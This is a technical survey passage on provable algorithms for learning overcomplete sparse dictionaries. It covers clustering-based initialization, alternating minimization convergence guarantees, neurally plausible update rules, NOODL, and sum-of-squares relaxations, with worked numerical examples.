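With averaging, each additional decimal digit of accuracy takes a hundred times as many samples, so Arora and colleagues use it only until every column is within 1/(100k) of its true value. They then run an iterative procedure similar to K-SVD, which performs the following steps in each round on a fresh set of about m log² m samples.

1. For each sample y, take its support to be the estimated columns bⱼ with |⟨y, bⱼ⟩| > ½. With an initial error this small, and μ/√n below 1/(k log k), this always gives the correct support.
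2. Compute the coefficients on those columns by least squares.
3. To update b₁, take every sample with ⟨y, b₁⟩ > ½, subtract the contributions of its other columns, and average what remains. Rescale the average to length one.

To see why this helps, suppose that the other columns are already exact, and let e = a₁ − b₁ be the error in the first. Least squares fits only part of e with the sample's other columns, and the subtraction then removes that part by mistake. The rest stays in the average and corrects b₁, so the new error is the average of the removed parts.

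If two samples share only a₁, the other columns in one are nearly perpendicular to those in the other, so the two sets cannot both absorb all of e. By the proof's figures, each round reduces the error to about 0.8 times its previous value, so about eleven rounds gain a decimal digit. The resources needed to reach error ε therefore grow with log(1/ε) rather than 1/ε². This refinement is a form of alternating minimization, and it converges only because the clustering supplies a good starting point.

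### The guarantee and its assumptions

The main theorem of Arora and colleagues combines these steps. It applies to any μ-incoherent dictionary with

k ≤ c · min(m^(2/5), √n/(μ log n))

for a constant c. With high probability, the algorithm returns a dictionary that is column-wise ε-close to A, using a number of samples p of order

(m²/k²) log m + mk² log m + m log m log(1/ε).

The first term is the number of samples needed for clustering, and the second matches the number needed to average down to an error of order 1/k. The third is the number needed for refinement. At m = 100,000 and k = 10, with all constants set to 1, the first term is more than a billion. The third is only about 16 million even for ε = 10⁻⁶, where plain averaging would need 10¹⁸ samples. The running time is about p²n because the algorithm compares every pair of samples. That is about 10²² operations in this example,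 so the method is hardly practical even though it runs in polynomial time.

For groups of ℓ samples, the power of m in the sparsity limit rises to (ℓ−1)/(2ℓ−1). The main theorem then requires (m/k)^(ℓ−1) log m samples for clustering, whereas the separate clustering theorem requires (m²/k²) log m + k^(ℓ−2) m log² m. Both counts are polynomial for fixed ℓ and grow rapidly as k approaches √m.

The algorithm still works if the samples contain Gaussian noise, but the number of samples must grow by a factor of σ²/ε², where σ is the noise level. This removes the logarithmic dependence on ε, which no algorithm could keep, since estimating even a single vector from noisy copies takes about 1/ε² copies.

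The theorem needs the constant-factor limit on co-occurrence for groups of three columns. Without it, a new sample could often connect to three samples through three different columns, and the number of common neighbours would no longer distinguish the cases. Some columns may still never appear together, and others may appear together somewhat more often than if they were independent. Two columns that always appear together would violate the limit, because they co-occur m/k times as often as independent columns would, or 10,000 times in the example. Independent component analysis, an older method for unmixing signals, has provable versions for overcomplete dictionaries, but they require exact independence among any four positions of the support.

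The nonzero values, again with mean zero and sizes between 1 and C, must also be independent once the support is fixed. The test relies on the lower bound of 1. If both samples have a coefficient of 0.3 on the shared column, that column contributes only 0.09 to the inner product, well short of ½. Under the Bernoulli-Gaussian model, the product of the two coefficients exceeds ½ in absolute value in only about 41% of the pairs that share one column. Arora and colleagues sketch a variant that drops the lower bound and requires only that each coefficient has a reasonable chance of not being tiny. This variant finds most of each cluster rather than all of it and recovers the dictionary approximately.

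A second theorem weakens the assumptions much further. Pairs of columns may co-occur up to n^ν times as often as under independence, for a small constant ν, and triples up to a factor that grows more slowly than n^(1/4). The nonzeros need not have mean zero or be independent of each other, though their sizes still lie between 1 and C. Without random signs, the test must rely on the worst-case bound k²μ/√n, so the theorem requires

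k ≤ c · min(m^(1/4), n^(1/4 − ν/2)/√μ).

The method takes the top singular vector of each cluster, with an error of order k√μ/n^(1/4 − ν/2) regardless of the number of samples. When k is near its limit, this bound is constant, but most applications need an error of 1/k. Reaching that would require k to be at most about n^(1/8), which is about 3 when n = 10,000.

Even under the stronger assumptions, comparing pairs of samples does not work for sparsity k above √n. In a random dictionary, the unwanted part of the inner product is typically about k/√n, which exceeds a signal of size 1 once k passes √n. RIP would allow sparse recovery at much larger k, but Arora and colleagues leave extending their results to RIP dictionaries as a major open problem.

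They also tried a faster heuristic based on the same idea. It finds approximate clusters with a variant of the power method, which computes top singular vectors iteratively, and uses them to initialize K-SVD. They report that K-SVD then converges much more quickly and succeeds more often, but give no figures. K-SVD also did worse in their experiments when the coefficients did not average to zero, which suggests that this assumption matters in practice as well as in the proof.

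### A version with fewer samples and sparser codes

Agarwal, Anandkumar and Netrapalli (2013), in *A Clustering Approach to Learn Sparsely-Used Overcomplete Dictionaries*, start from the same kind of graph but search it differently. (They write d, r, s and n for the n, m, k and p used here.) For each edge, they take the two samples it joins as anchors and collect all their common neighbours. They then divide these neighbours into pairs and count how many of the pairs are joined by an edge.

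If the anchors share exactly one column, nearly all their common neighbours contain it, so nearly all pairs of those neighbours are connected. The proof bounds the unconnected share by 24k³/m, which is at most 1/64 under the sparsity condition. If the anchors share two columns, some of the common neighbours contain one and some contain the other, and more than 1/16 of the pairs are unconnected. The algorithm accepts the anchors if more than 61/64 of the pairs are connected. It then takes the top singular vector of the common neighbours as an estimate of the column, and discards the estimate if it is too close to one already on the list.

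Their assumptions are stricter than those of Arora and colleagues in several respects. Each support is a uniformly random set of exactly k positions, so no column may favour another. The nonzeros have mean zero, with sizes between two positive constants b and B. The dictionary must be μ-incoherent, and in addition it may not stretch any vector by more than a constant times √(m/n). The sparsity limit is

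k < c · min((b/B) · n^(1/4)/√(2μ), (m/1536)^(1/3)).

The n^(1/4) comes from bounding the unwanted terms by their worst case, although the model has random signs. The exponent 1/3 comes from using two anchors, since the formula (ℓ−1)/(2ℓ−1) also gives 1/3 for ℓ = 2. With n = 10,000, m = 100,000, b = B, μ = 1 and c = 1, the two limits are about 7 and 4.

In return, the method needs far fewer samples. For a constant error, p is of order m log m, whereas the method of Arora and colleagues needs on the order of m² log m/k² samples. A few wrongly included samples in a cluster do little harm here, because the singular vector depends on the bulk of the samples.

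However, the estimate is only approximate. With b = B, the squared error in each column is at most

32k(μ₁/√(nk) + μ₁²/n + k³/m),

plus terms that shrink with more samples, where μ₁ is the constant in the bound on stretching. For this to vanish as the problem grows, k has to grow more slowly than m^(1/4), and not just m^(1/3). The constants are also large. For a random dictionary with n = 10,000 and m = 100,000, μ₁ is about 1.3, and at k = 4 the bound is about 0.95. The theorem requires it to be below ¼, so it guarantees nothing at this size.

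A second stage makes the recovery exact when all the nonzeros are ±1 and every estimated column is within 1/(20k) of the true one. Agarwal and colleagues compute each code by ℓ1 minimization with the estimated dictionary, allowing for a small mismatch. The distance between the resulting code and the true one is at most 9/20, so rounding each entry to −1, 0 or 1 gives the true code. Least squares with these codes then returns A exactly. But an initial error this small requires k to be of order min(n^(1/5), m^(1/6)) or less, which is below 7 for n = 10,000 and m = 100,000 even before the constants. Rounding also requires knowing the possible values in advance. For general coefficients, *Learning Sparsely Used Overcomplete Dictionaries* (Agarwal, Anandkumar and colleagues, 2014) replaces this single correction with repeated rounds of alternating minimization that start from the clustering estimate.

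## Alternating minimization from a good starting estimate

Clustering gives a close but inexact estimate of each column of A. Alternating minimization, the method practitioners use, can then refine it by computing codes with the current estimate, refitting the dictionary to those codes and repeating. Whether this converges to A depends mainly on how close the first estimate is. For n = 10,000 and k = 10, the largest starting distance allowed ranges from a few millionths to about a tenth, depending on the proof.

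### The first basin of attraction

Several earlier papers had proved that the true pair (A, X) is a local minimum of the ℓ1 norm of X subject to Y = AX, but they gave no algorithm that reaches this minimum rather than another one. Agarwal, Anandkumar and colleagues (2013) proved in *Learning Sparsely Used Overcomplete Dictionaries via Alternating Minimization* that a standard form of alternating minimization reaches the true pair from any start within a stated distance of it. Let B be the current estimate and e a bound on the error of its columns. Each round has three steps.

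1. For each sample y, find the code x with the smallest ℓ1 norm that satisfies ‖y − Bx‖ ≤ e.
2. Set every coefficient of size 9ke or less to zero.
3. Replace B with the least-squares fit of the samples to these codes, and rescale its columns to length one.

The proof follows the error through one round. Write X̂ for the estimated codes. The least-squares fit is YX̂⁺, where X̂⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of X̂, so that X̂X̂⁺ is the identity. Since Y = AX, the new estimate differs from A by

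A(X − X̂)X̂⁺.

So the dictionary is wrong only to the extent that the codes are. After thresholding, the codes have errors only where the true code is nonzero, and each error is at most 9ke. The matrix (X − X̂)X̂⁺ determines how much of the other columns leaks into a given column, and this is at most 1968k²/√m times the largest code error. Finally, A stretches any vector by at most μ₁√(m/n), the same bound that the clustering algorithm of Agarwal, Anandkumar and Netrapalli needs. Multiplying the three gives 17,712μ₁k³e/√n. Rescaling the columns raises the constant a little, and the theorem uses

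new error bound = (25,050μ₁k³/√n) · e.

The theorem requires this factor to be below ½, so k can grow only like n^(1/6). The constants are also so large that even k = 1 requires n above 2.5 billion, since μ₁ is at least 1. Each column of the starting estimate must be within 1/(2592k²) of the true column, which is about 0.000004 at k = 10.

The theorem's other assumptions are weaker than those of the clustering results. It assumes RIP at level 2k, with δ₂ₖ < 0.1, instead of incoherence. The supports are uniformly random sets of k positions, but the nonzero values may be arbitrarily small. If the threshold deletes a small true coefficient, the resulting error is no larger than the proof already allows.

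The algorithm also uses the same samples in every round, on the order of m² log m of them, and reaches any accuracy with them. Most such proofs require fresh samples each round because the current estimate depends on the samples already used. Agarwal and colleagues avoid this by bounding the leakage for every possible pattern of code errors on the true supports, so the bound holds however the errors arose.

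The clustering stage must then supply a very accurate starting estimate. With the clustering algorithm of Agarwal, Anandkumar and Netrapalli, this requirement limits k to order min(n^(1/9), m^(1/8)), and n^(1/9) is 2.8 for n = 10,000. The averaging method from Arora, Ge and Moitra's 2014 clustering paper is accurate enough for k up to m^(1/6), so the limit on k is instead the n^(1/6) from the convergence theorem, which is 4.6 for the same n, ignoring constants.

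In simulations, the method works from much worse starting estimates than the theorem allows. With n = 100, m = 200, k = 3 and about 8,000 samples, the estimate from clustering had an error of 0.56, more than 10,000 times what the theorem permits. Five rounds of alternating minimization reduced it to 10⁻⁶. In another experiment, the number of samples needed grew in proportion to m rather than m². These problems are small, but the results suggest that the limits on the starting estimate and the number of samples come from the proof rather than the method.

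### Descent on an unknown convex function

If the true codes x were known, the reconstruction error Σ‖y − Bx‖² would be a convex function of B whose only minimum is the true dictionary A, and gradient descent would reach A from any starting point. "Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding" (Arora et al., 2015) analyzes alternating minimization as approximate gradient descent on this unknown function. The algorithm has only estimated codes, so the direction of each step is slightly off, and the proof has to show that the steps still move the estimate toward A.

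Take one column at a time. Let z be its current estimate, z* the true column, and g the direction that the algorithm subtracts, so that the next estimate is z − ηg for some step size η. The direction g is (α, β, ε)-correlated with z* if

⟨g, z − z*⟩ ≥ α‖z − z*‖² + β‖g‖² − ε.

The left side is large when the step heads toward z*. The α term requires progress in proportion to the remaining distance, and the β term rules out long steps that go mostly sideways. The bias ε is the amount by which the direction may fall short of these requirements, and is unrelated to the accuracy ε in the recovery theorems. The true gradient of a smooth, strongly convex function satisfies the condition with ε = 0.

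The condition implies convergence in three lines. Expanding the squared distance after one step gives

‖z − ηg − z*‖² = ‖z − z*‖² − 2η⟨g, z − z*⟩ + η²‖g‖²
≤ (1 − 2αη)‖z − z*‖² − η(2β − η)‖g‖² + 2ηε
≤ (1 − 2αη)‖z − z*‖² + 2ηε.

The second line substitutes the condition for the inner product. The third drops a term that cannot be positive as long as η ≤ 2β. Each step therefore multiplies the squared error by 1 − 2αη and adds 2ηε. Repeated over s steps, the additions form a geometric series with sum at most ε/α, so the squared error is at most

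(1 − 2αη)ˢ‖z⁰ − z*‖² + ε/α,

where z⁰ is the starting estimate. The error shrinks geometrically until it reaches about √(ε/α), and there the guarantee stops improving.

This argument concerns only the direction of movement, so it applies to any way of estimating the codes. Arora and colleagues therefore use a single matrix multiplication instead of ℓ1 minimization, whose solution has no closed form and is hard to analyse when B is wrong.

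### A rule that neurons could carry out

Their simplest algorithm repeats two steps on fresh samples:

x = threshold(Bᵀy) for each sample,
B ← B + η · average of (y − Bx) sgn(x)ᵀ.

The threshold keeps entries of size at least C/2 and sets the rest to zero, where C is a lower bound on the size of the true nonzeros. The function sgn replaces each entry of x by 1, −1 or 0. The update has the opposite sign in the published algorithm, but the proof uses the sign given here. For a single column bᵢ, the update takes the residuals y − Bx of the samples whose code uses that column, flips their sign where the coefficient is negative, and moves bᵢ in the direction of their average.

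Arora and colleagues call the rule neurally plausible. A network can store B in the strengths of its connections, and each connection changes according to the residual at one end and the sign of the activity at the other. The rule closely resembles Olshausen and Field's, which uses x itself in place of sgn(x).

The proof needs the threshold to find the correct support and signs. The inner product of bᵢ with a sample is

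⟨bᵢ, y⟩ = ⟨bᵢ, aᵢ⟩xᵢ + Σ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩xⱼ,

where the sum runs over the sample's other columns. If the sample uses aᵢ, the first term has size close to C or more, and otherwise it is zero. The sum has mean zero because the coefficients have random signs. If bᵢ is within δ of aᵢ, its variance is at most about 2μ²k/n + 8δ². The part with μ is small whenever k is well below n/μ², so it is not what holds k near √n. The familiar limit enters through the part with δ. Its factor of 8 relies on k ≤ √n/(2μ), which guarantees that the sample's k columns together stretch no vector by more than a factor of 2. The part with δ also determines the starting point. For all m inner products to land on the correct side of C/2, the variance must be below a small constant over log m, so δ has to be of order 1/√(log m) or less. The theorems assume a slightly closer start, of order 1/log n. For n = 10,000 that is about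 0.11, if the constant is 1, or an angle of about 6 degrees between bᵢ and aᵢ.

The errors in the columns must also not all point in the same direction. The theorems require ‖B − A‖ ≤ 2‖A‖, where ‖·‖ is the largest factor by which a matrix stretches a vector. For a random dictionary with n = 10,000 and m = 20,000 columns, the right side is about 5. If every column had an error of 0.1 along one common vector, ‖B − A‖ would be about 14. Arora and colleagues prove that the rule preserves the bound at each step.

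The remaining assumptions are that A is μ-incoherent with ‖A‖ of order √(m/n), that m is at most a constant times n, and that

k ≤ c · √n/(μ log n)

for a small constant c. Each column occurs with probability of order k/m and each pair with probability of order k²/m². The nonzeros have mean zero, variance one, size at least C and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, and are pairwise independent. Under these conditions the rule converges geometrically until every column has an error of order √(k/n), using about mk fresh samples per step (up to logarithms) and time of order mnp. When m is close to n, the 2014 clustering algorithm can approach this sparsity only by comparing larger and larger groups of samples.

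### The bias and how to remove it

Even with unlimited samples, the rule never quite reaches A, because the code Bᵀy is wrong when the columns are not perpendicular. For example, say B already equals A and the columns are a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ ≈ (0.1, 0.995), whose inner product is 0.1. The sample a₁ + a₂ has inner product 1.1 with both columns, so its reconstruction is 1.1a₁ + 1.1a₂ and its residual is −0.1a₁ − 0.1a₂. The sample a₁ − a₂ has inner products 0.9 and −0.9, so its residual is 0.1a₁ − 0.1a₂. The coefficient of a₁ is positive in both samples, so the rule averages the residuals without flipping their signs and gets −0.1a₂. This moves the estimate of a₁ away from a₂, although the estimate was already correct. More samples of the same kind do not help, because the −0.1a₂ term is the same whichever sign a₂'s coefficient has.

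In a large dictionary, each column receives such a push from every other column, but only on samples that contain both. Arora and colleagues compute the average direction for column i as

gᵢ = wᵢ(λᵢbᵢ − aᵢ + rᵢ),

where wᵢ is of order k/m, λᵢ = ⟨bᵢ, aᵢ⟩ is close to 1 and rᵢ is the sum of the pushes. The size of rᵢ is at most about (k/m)‖B‖², which is of order k/n. The direction is thus nearly wᵢ(bᵢ − aᵢ), the ideal one. It satisfies the correlation condition with α of order k/m, β of order m/k and ε of order k³/(mn²), which makes √(ε/α) of order k/n. The step size η must be of order m/k, because only a fraction k/m of the samples contribute to any one column. With about mk samples per step instead of infinitely many, sampling error raises the guaranteed final error from k/n to √(k/n).

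For n = 10,000 and k = 10, k/n is 0.001 and √(k/n) is 0.032. The table shows the error as the contraction is applied repeatedly from a starting error of 0.1, with 1 − 2αη = 0.6 and all other constants set to 1.

| Step | Error without bias | Error with floor k/n | Error with floor √(k/n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.077 | 0.077 | 0.080 |
| 2 | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| 5 | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.041 |
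| 10 | 0.0078 | 0.0078 | 0.032 |
| 20 | 0.0006 | 0.0012 | 0.032 |
| 40 | 0.000004 | 0.0010 | 0.032 |

The bias has no visible effect at first, but it eventually accounts for all the remaining error. Whether this matters depends on k, because most applications need an error of about 1/k. An error of √(k/n) is below 1/k only when k³ < n, which means k can be at most 21 for n = 10,000. The floor k/n is below 1/k for all k below √n.

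A modified rule removes the bias. To update column i, it subtracts from every other column of B its component along bᵢ, then decodes with the resulting matrix. The push from column j was proportional to the inner product between aᵢ and the vector used for column j. That vector is now perpendicular to bᵢ, so the inner product depends only on aᵢ − bᵢ and vanishes as bᵢ approaches aᵢ. In the example, the two residuals become equal and opposite and average to zero. This version converges to an error smaller than any fixed power of 1/n. But Arora and colleagues analyse it for exact averages, and claim only that some polynomial number of samples is enough.

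They also analyse a variant of Olshausen and Field's original rule. Its error terms are harder to control, and the proof needs a limit on how often three columns occur together and an extra step that projects B onto a convex set after each update. The error then falls to order √m·k/n in the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared column errors. The error in a typical column is then of order k/n, but a few columns may be worse.

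### Finding the start by reweighting

A start within 1/log n of every column has to come from somewhere, and Arora and colleagues supply it with a method that never sorts samples into clusters. It picks two samples u and v and computes from fresh samples the weighted average

M = average of ⟨y, u⟩⟨y, v⟩ yyᵀ.

Suppose u and v share exactly one column, a₁, and all nonzeros are ±1. If y contains a₁ with coefficient x₁, then ⟨y, u⟩ and ⟨y, v⟩ are roughly x₁ times the coefficients of a₁ in u and v, respectively. Their product, the weight, contains x₁², so it has the same sign for all such y. If y instead shares one column with u and a different one with v, the weight is positive as often as negative, and these samples mostly cancel. M is therefore close to a large multiple of a₁a₁ᵀ, whose top singular vector is a₁.

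The surviving part is of order k/m, while the proof bounds everything else by a small constant times k/(m log n). The singular values of M therefore show how many columns u and v share: none is large if they share no columns, and the second is large as well as the first if they share two. The algorithm keeps the top singular vector only when the first singular value is at least of order k/m and the second is below order k/(m log m), and discards it if it is within 1/log m of a vector already on the list. With m = 20,000 and k = 10, about 0.5% of pairs share a column, so most pairs yield no vector. The user does not need to know m in advance, which is useful because the number of columns is usually unknown in practice.

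The method draws its pairs from about m samples and computes all the weighted averages from another set of about mk. For n = 10,000, m = 20,000 and k = 10, mk is 200,000, while the leading term in the number of samples needed for clustering, m²/k², is 4 million, ignoring logarithms in both. Clustering must decide whether each pair of samples shares a column. This method decides only after averaging, so individual inner products can be unreliable.

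The detailed theorem for the initialization requires k below order √n/(μ log³ n), so the complete algorithm's limit on k is lower than that of the update rules by a factor of log² n. The initialization also takes time of order mn²p, which is n times that of an update step on the same number of samples. The extra time comes from a final projection that the proof uses, which Arora and colleagues suspect is unnecessary.

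Nguyen, Wong and Hegde redid the analysis in *Provably Accurate Double-Sparse Coding* (2017) for samples with Gaussian noise of variance σ² in each coordinate, and found that the method needs about mk + σ²mn²/k samples. If σ² = 1/n, the noise vector is about as long as one dictionary column, and the second term is mn/k. In the example above, that term is 20 million samples, a hundred times the noiseless number.

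Nguyen and colleagues reduce this requirement for dictionaries whose columns are sparse, with at most r nonzero entries in a known basis. The diagonal entries of M are then largest at the coordinates where the shared column is nonzero, so the algorithm finds those coordinates first and computes a singular vector of an r × r matrix instead of an n × n one. This takes about mr + σ²mnr/k samples. At σ² = 1/n the noise term is mr/k, which is no larger than the first term.

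### Recovering the codes as well

All these theorems guarantee recovery of only the dictionary, so the codes must be computed afterwards. If the dictionary still has errors, standard sparse recovery guarantees only that the computed code is near the true one in total distance, and the code may have nonzeros in the wrong places. *NOODL* (Rambhatla, Li and Haupt, 2019) recovers the dictionary and codes together, which also removes the bias.

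Their algorithm begins each round with the same threshold as before, then improves the code before using it. It repeatedly replaces x with

threshold(x − ηₓBᵀ(Bx − y)),

which is a gradient step on the reconstruction error followed by a smaller threshold. In the two-column example the initial code for a₁ + a₂ was (1.1, 1.1) instead of (1, 1). With ηₓ = 1, the iteration gives (0.99, 0.99), then (1.001, 1.001), and the error keeps falling by a factor of ten. (The theorem itself uses smaller steps.) The dictionary update is the same sign rule with rescaled columns, but the code no longer contains the cross-terms that pushed the columns apart.

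Rambhatla and colleagues prove that the errors in the dictionary and the codes both shrink geometrically to zero. Their assumptions are nearly the same as those of the neurally plausible rule, including a starting estimate within order 1/log n of the true dictionary, m of order n, and k up to order √n/(μ log n). Their method needs about mk² fresh samples per step instead of mk, and extra computation for the inner loop.

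In experiments with n = 1000, m = 1500 and 5,000 samples per step, NOODL converged geometrically to A at k = 10, 20 and 50, while both rules from the 2015 paper stalled at a visible error. One of those rules was supposed to be unbiased, but its theorem assumes exact averages, so 5,000 samples may have been too few. NOODL's own theorem requires 150,000 samples per step at k = 10, ignoring constants and logarithms. In a smaller test with n = 100 and k = 3, NOODL began to succeed once the number of samples per step reached m.

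NOODL also converged at k = 100, about three times √1000. This is surprising because the 2015 paper states that alternating minimization does not appear to work much beyond √n even in practice. An appendix to that paper suggests an explanation. If the supports are uniformly random and B is already close to A, thresholding finds the correct support for k up to order n/log n. The √n limit would then apply mostly to finding the starting estimate, and a method that begins near A could tolerate denser codes.

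### What a random start means

Practitioners rarely use these initializers. They fill B with random vectors or randomly chosen samples, and Arora and colleagues write that this often works but that they do not know how to analyse it. Both choices are far outside the region that the theorems cover, where the distance to a column is at most 0.11. A random unit vector in 10,000 dimensions is about 1.4 from every column. A sample with k = 10 equal nonzeros, rescaled to length one, has an inner product of about 0.32 with each column it combines, so it is about 1.2 from each of them.

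Some experiments use "random initialization" to mean a much easier start. To measure how many samples alternating minimization needs, Agarwal and colleagues started from the true dictionary A plus Gaussian noise with about half the norm of a column. This start is random, but constructing it requires knowing A.

In *Alternating minimization for dictionary learning with random initialization*, Chatterji and Bartlett (2017) seemed to prove convergence from a truly uninformed start. They measured error by the largest entry of B − A in magnitude, rather than by the length of a column, and assumed that no entry of A exceeds C_b/k in magnitude, where C_b is a small constant. They drew each entry of the initial B uniformly between −C_b/(2k) and C_b/(2k), so it differs from the corresponding entry of A by at most 1.5C_b/k. Their theorem claimed convergence from any B whose entries are all within 2C_b/k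 of those of A.

That cannot be right, because reordering the columns of A gives another dictionary that satisfies the same assumptions and generates the same samples. The random B is within 2C_b/k of that dictionary too, so the theorem would imply that the algorithm converges to both. In an erratum dated August 2019, Chatterji and Bartlett withdrew the claim and changed the title to end in "Local Convergence Guarantees". The corrected theorem requires a starting estimate within C_b/(2k) of A in every entry. It also requires that any two columns of A differ by at least 1.5C_b/k in some entry, even if the sign of one is flipped, so only one ordering of the columns can be that close to the starting estimate. The NOODL paper appeared before the erratum, and its literature survey lists random initialization as proved.

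The remaining local result relaxes other conditions. It drops the bound on how far A may stretch a vector, allows m to be any polynomial in n, and permits k up to order √n without the logarithmic factor. Each round solves an ℓ1 problem designed to tolerate errors in the dictionary, then takes a gradient step. This reduces the largest entry of the error to 7/8 of its previous value. The number of fresh samples grows as the inverse square of that error, so each round needs about 30% more than the one before.

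However, the bound on the entries of A limits k to at most C_b√n, because a column of length one must have an entry of absolute value at least 1/√n. Since C_b is below 1/2000, even k = 2 requires n above 16 million.

Later work on complete dictionaries still assumes a close start in its theorems but does not use one in practice. *Simple Alternating Minimization Provably Solves Complete Dictionary Learning* (2022) proves convergence from a start within order 1/log n of the true dictionary, and notes in a footnote that no practical implementation of the published initializers is known. Its experiments instead use a short warm-up, in which the threshold on the codes starts high and gradually falls. The warm-up performs about as well as a tailored start in the experiments, but the convergence theorem does not cover it.

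## Sum-of-squares algorithms for denser codes

The proofs for overcomplete dictionaries described so far only cover k up to about √n. In *Dictionary Learning and Tensor Decomposition via the Sum-of-Squares Method*, Barak, Kelner and Steurer (2014) handled larger k by averaging a high power of an inner product over many samples. They knew of only one earlier algorithm that handled denser codes, and it required the dictionary itself to be sparse.

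### Columns stand out in high moments

Take a unit vector u and average ⟨y, u⟩^d over the samples for some even number d. With vᵢ = ⟨aᵢ, u⟩, the inner product ⟨y, u⟩ equals Σvᵢxᵢ. For Bernoulli-Gaussian codes and d = 4, expanding the fourth power leaves only two kinds of terms, because any term with an odd power of some xᵢ averages to zero. The terms in xᵢ⁴ contribute 3θvᵢ⁴ each, and the terms in xᵢ²xⱼ² contribute 3θ²vᵢ²vⱼ² for each ordered pair. Dividing by 3θ, the average of xᵢ⁴, gives

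P(u) = Σvᵢ⁴ + θ(‖v‖⁴ − Σvᵢ⁴).

The first sum is large when u is a column, because one of the vᵢ is then 1, and tiny when u is a random direction, because all the vᵢ are then about 1/√n in size.

The table gives P(u), the average divided by the average of xᵢ^d, for a random dictionary with n = 10,000, m = 20,000 and θ = 0.01, so k = 200.

| d | u is a column | u is a random direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
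| 2 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.08 | 0.041 | 27 |
| 6 | 1.06 | 0.00084 | 1,270 |
| 8 | 1.08 | 0.000017 | 62,000 |

The second moment of the data is about the same along a column as along a random direction, but the eighth moment is 62,000 times larger along a column. This is because the data occasionally take very large values along a column, and higher powers give those values more weight.

Barak and colleagues prove a version of this for any even d. If the codes meet the conditions described below, with a sparsity parameter τ, and ‖A‖² is at most σ, then every unit vector u satisfies

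Σ⟨aᵢ, u⟩^d ≤ P(u) ≤ Σ⟨aᵢ, u⟩^d + τσ^d d^d.

For dictionaries with evenly spread columns, σ is m/n. The coefficients of P form a tensor, an n × … × n array with d indices, whose entries are averages of products of d coordinates of y. The sum Σ⟨aᵢ, u⟩^d corresponds to the tensor Σaᵢ^⊗d, where a^⊗d is the array of all products of d coordinates of a. Learning the dictionary therefore means splitting a noisy version of this tensor into components that correspond to the columns. Estimating the tensor accurately enough takes n^O(d)/τ² samples.

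### What the codes must satisfy

Barak and colleagues rescale the codes so that every xᵢ^d averages 1. They call the distribution (d, τ)-nice if the average of xᵢ^(d/2)xⱼ^(d/2) is at most τ for any two distinct positions i and j, and every product of d entries in which some xᵢ appears an odd number of times averages to zero. They also need the average of xᵢ^(2d) to be at most polynomial in n, which excludes codes whose moments come almost entirely from extremely rare events.

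If the nonzeros are ±1 and all positions are equally likely to be nonzero, the average in the first condition is the probability that xⱼ is nonzero given that xᵢ is. So τ limits how often two columns occur together. With θ = 0.001 and τ = 0.01, for example, a pair may occur together ten times as often as it would under independence. Bernoulli-Gaussian codes are (d, τ)-nice with τ = θ. The codes need not be exactly sparse, since many small nonzero entries barely affect the high moments. Barak and colleagues treat noise in the samples as part of the code.

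Some limit on τ is unavoidable. Suppose a₁ and a₂ are perpendicular, x₁ and x₂ are always nonzero together, and their values are independent Gaussians of equal variance. The distribution of (x₁, x₂) is then rotationally symmetric, so replacing a₁ and a₂ with (a₁ + a₂)/√2 and (a₁ − a₂)/√2 leaves the distribution of samples unchanged. No algorithm can distinguish the two dictionaries, however many samples it has. At d = 4 this code has τ = 1/3, well above what the theorems allow.

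The zero-average condition requires positive and negative values to cancel. Subtracting one sample from another makes each entry symmetric, but it nearly doubles k and does not remove every correlation between the signs of different entries. Barak and colleagues left open whether the condition is necessary.

The rescaling also matters because the averages of xᵢ^d must be within constant factors of each other. A column that occurs much less often than the others, or with much smaller coefficients, produces a lower peak. The algorithm finds the highest peaks first, and proving that it also finds the lower ones requires an incoherence assumption.

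### Why following the gradient fails

If P were exactly Σ⟨aᵢ, u⟩^d, one could try to climb from a random start to the nearest peak. But P also contains noise, which does not shrink with more samples because it comes from columns that occur together in the codes. In the example with d = 4, a random direction scores 0.041, of which only 0.0006 comes from the sum over columns, so nearly all of the score at a local search's starting point is noise.

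For Bernoulli-Gaussian codes, this noise is a multiple of ‖v‖⁴ plus a small correction, and one can estimate it from the second moment and subtract it. This makes independent codes easier to handle, and independent component analysis covers them. When the codes have unknown correlations, the noise can have its own peaks. Suppose it is the single term 0.01⟨w, u⟩⁴, where w is a random direction. This is within the allowed noise for τ = 0.01, but it creates a local maximum of height about 0.01 near w. Gradient ascent that starts near w stays there, although w is unrelated to the dictionary.

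The highest peaks are still in the right places. At a column, P is at least 1. If instead u has a squared inner product of at most 1 − ε with every column, then

Σ⟨aᵢ, u⟩^d ≤ (1 − ε)^((d−2)/2) Σ⟨aᵢ, u⟩² ≤ σ(1 − ε)^((d−2)/2).

For σ = 2 and ε = 0.1, the right side first drops below 1 at d = 16, and at d = 30 it is 0.46. In general, d must be of order (log σ)/ε. Any unit vector that nearly maximizes P is then close to a column, so the remaining task is to maximize a polynomial globally, which is NP-hard in general.

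### Relaxing a polynomial problem

The sum-of-squares method replaces such a problem with an easier one. The first step is to look for a probability distribution over unit vectors u that maximizes the average of P(u), instead of a single maximizer. The maximum value stays the same, since the best distribution puts all its weight on maximizers. The average of P is a linear function of the distribution's moments, which are the averages of products of coordinates of u. If one could describe which lists of numbers are the moments of some distribution, the problem would be to maximize a linear function over that set.

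The averages that come from actual distributions over unit vectors u have no efficient description, so the method keeps only conditions that are easy to check. It searches for a pseudo-distribution of degree ℓ, which is a rule Ẽ that assigns a number to every polynomial in u of degree at most ℓ and behaves like an average. Ẽ must be linear with Ẽ[1] = 1, Ẽ[q²] must be nonnegative for every polynomial q of degree at most ℓ/2, and replacing ‖u‖² with 1 in a polynomial must not change the value of Ẽ.

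The condition on squares means that a certain matrix, with one row and one column for each product of up to ℓ/2 coordinates, has no negative eigenvalues. Maximizing a linear function over such matrices is a semidefinite program, which standard algorithms solve in time n^O(ℓ).

A small example shows how degree 4 can rule out a false solution that degree 2 allows. Suppose u₁, u₂ and u₃ are each 1 or −1, and the goal is to minimize Q = u₁u₂ + u₁u₃ + u₂u₃. Two of the three must have the same sign, so the true minimum is −1. At degree 2, setting Ẽ[uᵢuⱼ] = −½ for every pair meets all the conditions and gives Ẽ[Q] = −1.5, which no actual distribution can reach. At degree 4, Ẽ[(1 + Q)²] must also be nonnegative. Since uᵢ² = 1, (1 + Q)² equals 4(1 + Q), so Ẽ[Q] is at least −1, which rules out the degree-2 solution.

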